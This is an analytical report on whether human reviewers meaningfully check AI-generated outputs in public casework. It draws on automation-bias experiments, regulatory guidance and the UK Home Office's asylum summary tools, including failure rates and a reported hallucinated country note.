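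According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted organisations in 2019 to monitor whether reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. If so, their decisions might count as solely automated. This monitoring would expose some rubber-stamping, but frequent agreement isn't proof of it, because reviewers should often agree with a tool that is usually right. A reviewer could also show that she had assessed a summary carefully and still not have noticed what it left out.

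Without such a requirement, organisations tend to offer weaker evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that teams asked about oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has the time or training.

Surveys have a similar weakness. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs. In the same research, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and "significant" could cover very different amounts of checking. The share of known errors that reviewers found would be more useful.

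### An expert who reads only the summary

Suppose the caseworker is an expert in refugee law who has also learned how models fail. She knows from a label that a model wrote the summary, and she has access to the transcript, time to read it and full authority to reject the summary. She reads the summary carefully, finds it convincing and refuses the claim without opening the transcript.

All five conditions hold, yet nobody has checked the summary. The conditions describe a person able to oversee an output. For oversight of a summary to be qualified, the definition must also require such a person to compare the summary with its source before the decision.

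Her expertise still has some value. She knows what usually comes up in an asylum interview, so she may notice that the summary omits the woman's family and check the transcript. She would also notice a claim that made no legal sense. But she cannot tell from expertise alone whether the woman was detained once or twice, because both are plausible.

An official with too many files to read could rely on a clerk's notes because the clerk had normally read the file. An agency could restore some of that assurance by having the interviewing officer check the summary soon after the interview. The officer heard the woman's whole account, so she could probably check one page much faster than a stranger could read 50. The expert could then reasonably rely on the summary, provided the officer did more than glance at it.

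The expert could also read selectively. The refusal depends on there having been a single short detention, so she might search the transcript for "police", "detained" and "arrested". That would take a few minutes and should lead her to page 31. It might also turn up the threat on page 38, but only because the woman mentioned that the man who made it came from the police station. If the woman had called him "the man from before", the search would have missed it.

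The rules differ on whether this expert qualifies. She appears to meet the AI Act's requirements, since she has the competence, training, authority and support, and Articles 14 and 26 do not require her to open the file. She also satisfies Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision.

Under the ICO's draft, the answer depends on whether the summary or the interview counts as the data behind the decision. She considered all of the summary, but only a model's version of the interview. She also weighed the claim herself, which a court might well regard as meaningful involvement. The regulator's earlier guidance was less favourable to her. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports that reviewers had to consider all the available input data, and the model's input was the transcript. Digital.govt.nz similarly tells New Zealand officials to make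 sure they understand the data they gave the tool.

The US test depends on how she uses the summary. If she relies on it alone, it is clearly a principal basis for her decision, so the tool is high-impact. If a colleague reads the whole transcript and uses the summary only to find her place in it, the agency could argue that the same tool is not high-impact. The agency therefore can't classify the tool correctly without finding out how often its staff open the transcript.

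## What reviewers catch and what they miss

An agency can count the errors its reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. To measure missed errors, researchers show officials, caseworkers or doctors an output known to be wrong and record how many accept it. Reviewers have done well in some of these experiments and badly in others. Their performance seems to depend largely on what they can compare the output with.

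### Scores and recommendations

Before generative AI, public-sector experiments mostly tested how people respond to a score or a recommendation. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands, which tested 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some of them that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In none of the experiments did the first group follow the prediction more often than the second, as it should have if people trusted machines too readily.

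The finding shows only that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert. They may have deferred too much to both. They also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas in the asylum case it is on page 31 of a transcript that the caseworker may never open.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find a different problem, which they call selective adherence. In the second study, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. The civil servants in the third study did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

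Police officers also seem to judge advice by what they already think. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could correct a recommendation that conflicts with what they know, but they are a poor safeguard against one that matches their prejudices.

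The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Even an unbiased reviewer would struggle to notice such a pattern when seeing one case at a time.

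Even experts can give up a correct judgement because of a single wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

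### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with generated answers about benefit rules. In mid-2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other programmes but do not decide their claims.

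A control group of 31 caseworkers had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how often the chatbot was wrong. The worst version gave 21 wrong answers out of 45, and the best gave none. The researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other chatbots.

The chatbot helped a good deal overall. Caseworkers without it answered 49% of the questions correctly, on a test that the researchers had made deliberately difficult. Those with a poor chatbot (53% to 73% accurate) scored 57%, and those with an excellent one (96% to 100% accurate) scored 76%. But the averages hide what happened when a suggestion was wrong. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the results were:

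| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions unaided, but a wrong chatbot suggestion led many of them to give up the right answer. On these questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 45. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right more than 81% of the time on easy questions to do more good than harm. On hard questions, where caseworkers knew little to begin with, it only has to be right about 17% of the time. The 81% figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. Still, a tool could clearly improve an office's average accuracy while making staff less accurate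 on the questions they know best.

The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement with good and bad chatbots did not differ significantly. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better on the test.

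Some caseworkers trusted the chatbot too little. When every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, although they could have scored 100% by copying the suggestions. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might therefore lead caseworkers to reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

Participants were not supposed to look anything up, so the trial mainly tests whether people recognise a wrong answer from what they already know. The expert who reads only the summary is in roughly the same position. Caseworkers who have the policy manual open and time to use it might well do better. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, but those who passed showed a similar pattern.

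The published summary of Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of the chatbot on which the trial was based, reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. The 40% appears to be relative, since a rise from 49% to about 70% is an improvement of 43%. In a 14-week pilot under real working conditions, use of the chatbot tended to decline.

### Doctors and AI-written drafts

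Doctors increasingly use generative models to draft replies to patients. Like a caseworker, the doctor receives a message and a finished reply and has to decide whether to send it. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with 18 drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, some false statements and some harmful omissions.

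The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt inadequately with the errors. Yet three quarters of the physicians considered the tool safe to use. Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate, but the failure involved more than one difficult draft or a few careless doctors.

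Reviewers trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the training helped.

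A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested it, and 40% of the time when the tool was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the tool, but their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right.

### When review works

Careful review can remove most of the errors in a text. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In that case, software transcribed a doctor's dictation, professional transcriptionists corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The transcriptionists had the recording and the doctor had spoken the words, so both had a source to compare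 with the note.

Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, have also done well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model's suggestion. Their accuracy fell after they saw the suggestion in 32 of 5,264 assisted observations (0.6%). In 12 of those 32, they had adopted a wrong suggestion.

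The 0.6% is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the observations. A better measure of how often a wrong suggestion did harm is 12 out of 120, or 10%, which is still far lower than the figures for radiologists and caseworkers. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, but access to the source does not fully explain the difference, because the radiologists could also see the mammograms.

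In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in 29 they switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Harmful switches were rare, at about 7%, but more common than helpful ones. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

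A reviewer should also improve on what the tool can do alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by a small margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better than the people, and to gain it when the people were better. They did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

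Newer trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not automatically outperform AI alone.

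These averages do not show that agencies should drop the reviewer. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average score might still prevent the few errors that would send someone back to danger, and the law may require a person to decide. But Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer is most valuable when she has information that the output lacks, as the interviewing officer does.

### Why prose is harder to check than a score

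In most of the experiments above, people reviewed a category, a diagnosis or a short answer. A page of prose is probably harder to review, although the evidence is patchy. Fluent writing can make a claim seem reliable, the text can influence what a reviewer thinks about before she has formed her own view, and she may not notice what it leaves out.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain the argument about fluency in detail, using policing as their example. An officer who receives a risk score can see that it is a machine's estimate and that she has to decide what to do with it. A generated assessment reads like a note from a colleague, but it can be fluent even when its conclusion is wrong, so the officer doesn't get the same warning that a colleague's muddled reasoning would give her.

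Relins and Birks measured none of this themselves, and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. They rely partly on an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the experiment measured how well models change people's opinions, not how well an officer checks a summary, and summarising tools are not instructed to persuade.

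*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also states that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* only calls this plausible, noting that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same mistake in a polished paragraph and in a bare list, then comparing how often reviewers correct each version. Until somebody does, the mammogram study is a reason not to put too much weight on style, because a suggested category alone badly misled the radiologists.

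The argument about framing is that a summary determines which questions a reviewer asks. If the summary lists one short detention, the caseworker will naturally ask whether that shows a continuing risk. She may reason well about that, and even check on page 9 how long the detention lasted, without asking whether there was another. If she were given a score instead of a summary, she would have to find the facts herself.

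Experiments only partly support the concern that seeing a model's opinion first harms a reviewer's judgment. One of the trials that *AI Consilium* summarises compared doctors who got the model's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so seeing the model's opinion first is not necessarily harmful. But those doctors also had the case details, whereas a caseworker who reads only the model's summary has no other version of the facts.

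Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors that human auditors found in AI-written clinical notes, according to *One note in three* (2026). The range may be wide partly because each audit had its own standard for what a note should include.

Automated checkers detect omissions much less reliably than false statements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate clinical notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. Language models then scored the original and damaged versions against the transcript. When a fact had been added or altered, the models gave the damaged note the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up. When a fact had been removed, they did so in only 50% to 63% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology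 papers. Seven were missed by every AI reviewer, and all seven were omissions.

The physicians who reviewed draft replies were poor at catching both omissions and false statements. They caught the two about equally often, as Fox and colleagues point out, although *For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to identify.

The kind of omission may explain this. A physician who reads a message about chest pain knows that the reply should mention emergency care, so its absence stands out even if she checks nothing. An experienced caseworker might notice that a summary never mentions the family, but she would have no reason to suspect that it had left out a threat to a brother from a man at the police station. The experiment with draft replies is therefore good evidence about predictable omissions, but weak evidence about whether reviewers notice missing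 facts that are specific to one file.

### How many faulty summaries get through

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how often they check and how well they check. Suppose that a tool writes 1,000 summaries, of which 90 contain a fault that matters. Reviewers open the source in 40% of cases, and when they do, they notice 70% of the faults. These rates are assumptions, although 9% is also roughly the error rate that the Home Office reported from its pilot of an asylum summary tool. Then:

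1. Reviewers open the source for 36 of the 90 faulty summaries (90 × 0.4).
2. They notice the fault in about 25 of those (36 × 0.7).
3. The other 65 pass.

Every one of the 1,000 summaries has had a human reviewer, but the reviewers have caught only 28% of the faults. A change in any of the assumptions has a different effect:

| Change | Faulty summaries that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Reviewers notice every fault when they open the source | 54 |
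| The tool produces half as many faulty summaries | 32 |
| Reviewers open the source every time | 27 |

At these rates, getting reviewers to check every time would help much more than training them to find every fault when they check. The 70% is also a high estimate. If reviewers found only a third of the faults when they checked, as the physicians did with the draft replies, 78 would pass.

The agency's records would show that reviewers rejected 25 of 1,000 summaries, which looks like an error rate of 2.5%, when the true rate is 9%. Managers who saw the lower figure might reasonably conclude that the tool was reliable and that staff could spend less time checking it. Reviewers would then reject fewer summaries, which would make the tool look even more reliable.

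The calculation assumes that reviewers catch nothing when they don't open the source. But some faults are visible in the summary itself, such as conflicting dates. If reviewers caught 10% of faults this way, about 59 would pass instead of 65. The calculation also assumes that reviewers open the source at random. Reviewers who open it when something looks odd will do better if faulty summaries tend to look odd, but the faulty summary "Police detained her once" looks normal.

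Some of the 65 faults would probably make no difference to the decision, and a later reviewer or an appeal might catch others. So 65 is an estimate of how many faults get past the check, not how many people wrongly lose their cases.

### The cost of checking

If reviewers miss faults because they don't open the source, the obvious answer is to require them to open it every time. Relins and Birks object that this would defeat the purpose of the tool. Their argument runs as follows:

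1. With a narrow tool such as a risk score, the official does something different from the tool. She adds context it lacks and decides what to do with its estimate.
2. A generative model that writes a summary or an assessment does the official's own analytical work.
3. To find an error in that work, she must already know the correct analysis or produce it herself.
4. If she already knows it, she didn't need the tool. If she has to produce it, she repeats the work that the tool was meant to save.
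5. An agency therefore can't have both the full saving of time and meaningful oversight.

The argument is close to right for the asylum summary. Suppose a caseworker without the tool needs 100 minutes to read the transcript and 40 to write a summary, or 140 in all. With the tool, she could read the finished summary in five minutes and save 135. If she also has to read the whole transcript and spend 15 minutes comparing the two, the job takes about 115 minutes and she saves 25, less than a fifth of the saving the agency might have expected.

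Reading 1,000 files in full would take about 1,670 hours. At the rates assumed earlier, reviewers would find 63 faults, or one for about every 26 hours of reading. That might be worthwhile when a fault could send someone back to danger, but it would be hard to justify for a summary of feedback about a website.

Evidence from medicine suggests that reviewing AI drafts takes significant time, although less when the reviewer already knows the case. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note. Writing a note from scratch might well take longer, and a doctor who has just seen the patient doesn't need to replay the consultation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all draft replies to patients in real pilots needed edits, and that measured time savings were inconsistent,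 even though many clinicians felt less burdened. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health describes a 2026 analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, led by Dartmouth researchers, which found that AI drafts could sometimes add to the editing work.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds for casework, reviewers will do the least checking on summaries of the longest and most complicated files, even though those summaries have the most to leave out.

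But the third step of Relins and Birks's argument is not true of every task, so they go too far when they call the combination of productivity and oversight incoherent. People can often confirm an answer much faster than they could have found it. A caseworker might spend half an hour searching several hundred pages of guidance for the deadline for a late reply. If a policy tool quotes the paragraph and links to it, she can confirm the wording in a minute. She should also look for exceptions, which takes longer, but she still saves most of the half hour. She can also quickly check a date of birth against the form it came from, or a calculation whose figures are all on the page.

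Some claims in a summary are easier to check than others. If each of 30 statements has a page reference and takes 30 seconds to check, the caseworker can check them all in 15 minutes. She would catch many of the false statements and still save about two hours. But a page reference can't confirm that something happened only once or reveal what the summary left out. Finding those errors requires reading the whole file, unless somebody in the process already knows it.

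A tool can also improve decisions without saving time. The caseworkers in Los Angeles took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. In an earlier trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors with GPT-4 took longer over decisions about patient care but made better ones. An agency could similarly have a caseworker read the transcript as before, write down the main facts, and then check the model's summary for anything she had missed. The summary might include a second detention that she had overlooked on page 31, but each case would take slightly longer than it did before the agency bought the tool.

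## Human review in practice: asylum, immigration and benefits casework

The Home Office says that its asylum caseworkers must read all the evidence in a case. It also says that its summary tool lets them review an interview transcript 23 minutes faster. Both statements could be true, but caseworkers may be saving time by reading less of the transcript. The 23-minute figure comes from a 2024 pilot in which specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. Since the tool went live in April 2026, specialists have checked only a tiny share of summaries.

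### The pilot of the summary tool

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries.

The department tried the summary tool in two of its decision-making units for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the spring, 60 caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group of 15 worked without it. In the autumn, 45 used it and 15 worked without it. Across both periods, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

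Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a post on his newsletter about AI, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, and someone who returns to a case after a few weeks can probably read the transcript faster if she already knows what the claim is about. But if both groups read at the same speed, the group with the tool read about a third less. The evaluation does not report how much of each transcript anyone read, so its results don't distinguish faster reading from skipped pages.

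Technical specialists, whose normal work includes checking the quality of interviews and decisions, reviewed every summary before the pilot used it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Because caseworkers never saw the summaries most likely to mislead them, the pilot provides very little evidence about whether a caseworker would notice a bad summary without specialist review. The specialists may also have missed some faulty summaries, so the true share could be higher than 9%.

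The department found no effect on the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample from each group and upheld similar proportions of the decisions. None of the reasons they gave for not upholding a decision related to the tool. The evaluation doesn't state how many decisions they reviewed. Even if they had reviewed all 429 logged cases, they could easily have missed a difference of up to about ten percentage points between the groups. Any effect they measured would also have been that of summaries that had already passed the filter.

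The Home Office interviewed 11 of the caseworkers about whether they had come to rely on the tool. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, because it did not replace any stage of the process. The Los Angeles trial of a benefits chatbot suggests that people are poor judges of whether a tool has influenced their decisions.

The survey results come from only 26 of the 60 users, who replied in the spring. The Home Office discarded the autumn survey because it had only six replies. Of the spring respondents, 77% felt the summary helped them to understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents about six caseworkers. Their doubts could be useful, since a caseworker who doubts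 a summary has a reason to open the transcript.

The summary has no page references, so a caseworker who opens the original document has to find the relevant passage herself. The designers left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The Home Office said it could revisit that choice.

The evaluation acknowledges that the pilots were small, that the department picked units that were available rather than representative, and that the data came from participants' own reports. The Home Office recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, continuously monitoring their accuracy in the early stages, and fully evaluating them after deployment.

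### The policy search tool

The policy tool saved more time, and there is less reason to suspect that the saving came from reduced checking. The Home Office tested it in two other units between October and December 2024, with 50 users, a comparison group of 30, and 270 and 214 logged cases. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

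Much of that is probably time spent searching rather than checking. The tool supplied references, and the Home Office designed it so that caseworkers would still need to open the full country note. Users said the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers accurately represented the notes.

Those figures record users' opinions. The evaluation mentions no expert check of the tool's answers like the one that removed 9% of the summaries, so there is no error rate to compare. The department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. The UK's borders inspector later found that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a summary of WIRED magazine's reporting.

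### How many live summaries fail

Just before the summary tool went live, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered all the documents submitted in support of it (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He did not mention any screening of summaries before use. The tool had become operational on 27 April, while the department was still setting out its plans for evaluation and feedback.

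The main source on what happened next is the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions. Over six months, it filed freedom of information requests and worked with two MPs who put 11 written questions to ministers. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries the tool generated between April and July.

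The 0.3% is an estimate, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The Open Rights Group divided the 203 summaries that the specialists checked by an estimated 70,000 cases that the department processed over four months, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. But the tool was live for only about three of those months, and some cases may not have needed a summary. Counting three months of cases at the same rate would put the share at about 0.4%. If the tool wrote only 20,000 summaries, the share would still be only about 1%.

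According to Illingworth, who read the released figures, 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had reached this stage failed it. The data therefore supports several failure rates. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which are valid only if the specialists chose the summaries at random.

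| What counts as a failure | Summaries out of 203 | Rate | Range if the sample was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 | 15% | About 10% to 20% |
| Failed the first review | 45 | 22% | About 16% to 28% |
| Did not clearly pass the first review | 64 | 32% | About 25% to 38% |

It is unclear how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. The rate across all summaries would be lower if they concentrated on ones that looked suspicious or came from complicated cases, and higher if they mostly checked short, simple interviews.

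In September 2026, the Home Office said that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Illingworth reports that the marking form has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

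Suppose a specialist marked the summary from the invented asylum case. The wrong number of detentions would lower its consistency score, though perhaps not enough to fail it. The missing threat would lower its relevance score, but that score doesn't affect the result. The specialist could still fail the summary as not useful, but a page that clearly sets out the basis of the claim would probably help a caseworker start to understand the case, even if it left things out.

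In the pilot, by contrast, specialists removed summaries that had missing information. The Open Rights Group describes the live failure rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, and the gap between 9% and 22% is too large to explain by chance in random samples of this size. But the specialists may have applied a stricter standard of usefulness in 2026, or a looser standard for omissions. The figures therefore do not prove that the tool got worse, though they make it hard to treat 9% as the live tool's error rate.

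Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool had written 20,000 summaries and 15% were faulty, there would have been 3,000 to report. Illingworth points out that people always under-report through voluntary channels, so the seven reports are poor evidence of how many summaries were faulty. Caseworkers may have noticed many errors, ignored the summary and moved on. That would protect the claimants in those cases, but the Home Office would not learn from the errors. The department cannot tell from the inbox whether caseworkers are catching errors or missing them.

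### The ministers' replies

The campaign group and the government agree on more facts than their language suggests. The replies below come from Norris and from Anna Turley, who succeeded him in July, and from the department's answers to questions and requests.

| Subject | Open Rights Group's claim | The government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the summaries | Nobody assures their quality | Caseworkers must read all the evidence, and quality checks ask whether they considered every document |
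| Checking the policy answers | Nobody checks the generated text | In April, specialist testing was continuing; by August, it had ceased |
| Telling claimants | The department does not tell them about the tools | They "are not specifically told" |
| Public register of algorithms | Neither tool is on it | The department is completing its records retrospectively |
| Independent audit | None is planned | The tools are still in early deployment |

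Specialists checked 203 of the summaries, so the group overstates its case when it says that nobody assures their quality. It presumably means that no one routinely checks a summary before a caseworker relies on it. That criticism is fair, because the tool's pilot depended on that check.

In the briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026), a campaigner at the group and a co-author at SOAS University of London, claim more precisely that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the tools' output against the source. Norris's answer seems to contradict this, but he described a duty to read the transcript, which a caseworker can do without comparing it with the summary. A caseworker who reads all 50 pages carefully will probably notice the second detention anyway, but one who reads them quickly to confirm the summary may miss it.

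The department's routine quality checks might not expose the problem. Assessors check whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but Illingworth reports that the checks do not cover the summary itself. An assessor could confirm that the transcript was on file and that the decision letter discussed it without noticing that the caseworker took the number of detentions from somewhere else.

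The two sides also disagree about whether the tools have made the system faster. The group calculates that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. This is weak evidence against the tools, because staffing could have changed and there may have been fewer cases to decide. WIRED reported that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June. The 23-minute saving does not show that the tools sped up the system either, because the pilot measured only one step in a long process.

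The public does not yet have good enough data to settle these questions. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling on a freedom of information request, allowed the department to withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots. The ICO is separately investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell the Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and how they learned to use them. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, and the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information.

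A new evaluation may also soon be out of date. The group says both tools use GPT-4o, while WIRED refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI told the magazine it would retire in January. If the department has to change models, the error rates from the evaluation will be for a tool that caseworkers no longer use.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. A barristers' opinion it commissioned, *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), supports its view that using them is probably unlawful.

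### The caseworkers who do the checking

Much depends on the people ministers describe as the safeguard. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) presents what the borders inspectorate found between June and December 2025, shortly before the summary tool went live. It describes an organisation short of both competence and time, two things a reviewer needs.

In 2023, the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers to reduce its backlog, without assessing whether they could analyse evidence, make decisions or write well. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months, an annual rate of 42.2%. The Home Office replied that the rate was lower than in 2021. In a survey by the inspectorate, 44% of caseworkers said they had received no mentoring. The typical caseworker reading a summary therefore probably lacks the long experience in refugee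 law that would help them notice what is missing.

Managers also pushed for speed by raising productivity targets in July 2025, although none of the main units was meeting its quality target. About 84% of the caseworkers who answered the survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Under those conditions, managers can easily build the 23 minutes a tool saves into caseworkers' targets, though Tuckett does not report that this has happened.

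Decision quality was poor before the summary tool arrived. The Home Office aimed for 75% of decisions to earn one of the two highest quality scores. It put the figure for the 12 months to October 2025 at 62%, while inspectors calculated 54% and could not reconcile the two. In an internal exercise, senior staff examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 of the 47 lacked enough evidence to support a decision.

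Those results can't be blamed on AI summaries, which were not yet in general use. Caseworkers who read transcripts without help also make mistakes, so a tool with a 15% failure rate might still be an improvement for some of them. But the Home Office has offered human review as the remedy for the tool's mistakes, and judging by its own figures, the reviewers seem to have been struggling already with the work they had.

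The specialists' checks can also be unreliable. Senior caseworkers who reviewed the specialists' assessments of decisions rated only 38% satisfactory. If the specialists who screened the pilot's summaries were no more reliable, the true share of faulty summaries could have been well above 9%.

Caseworkers may not learn about their errors when these come to light later. Inspectors found no regular feedback from appeal hearings on the quality of the original decisions. If a judge established that police had detained the woman twice, neither the caseworker nor the team that runs the tool would necessarily hear about it. Outsiders also lack the data on decision quality that would give them a good baseline for judging the tool's effect. Norris told Parliament in February 2026 that the Home Office had delayed publishing its 2024/25 data while it reviewed the method.

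### A country note that may never have existed

The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note on Morocco that supposedly showed they could return safely. Nobody could locate the note, and in July 2026 a British judge found that it had probably never existed, according to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), an article on the news site Bladi.net. WIRED reported that the judge accused the department of citing an "AI hallucinated" document.

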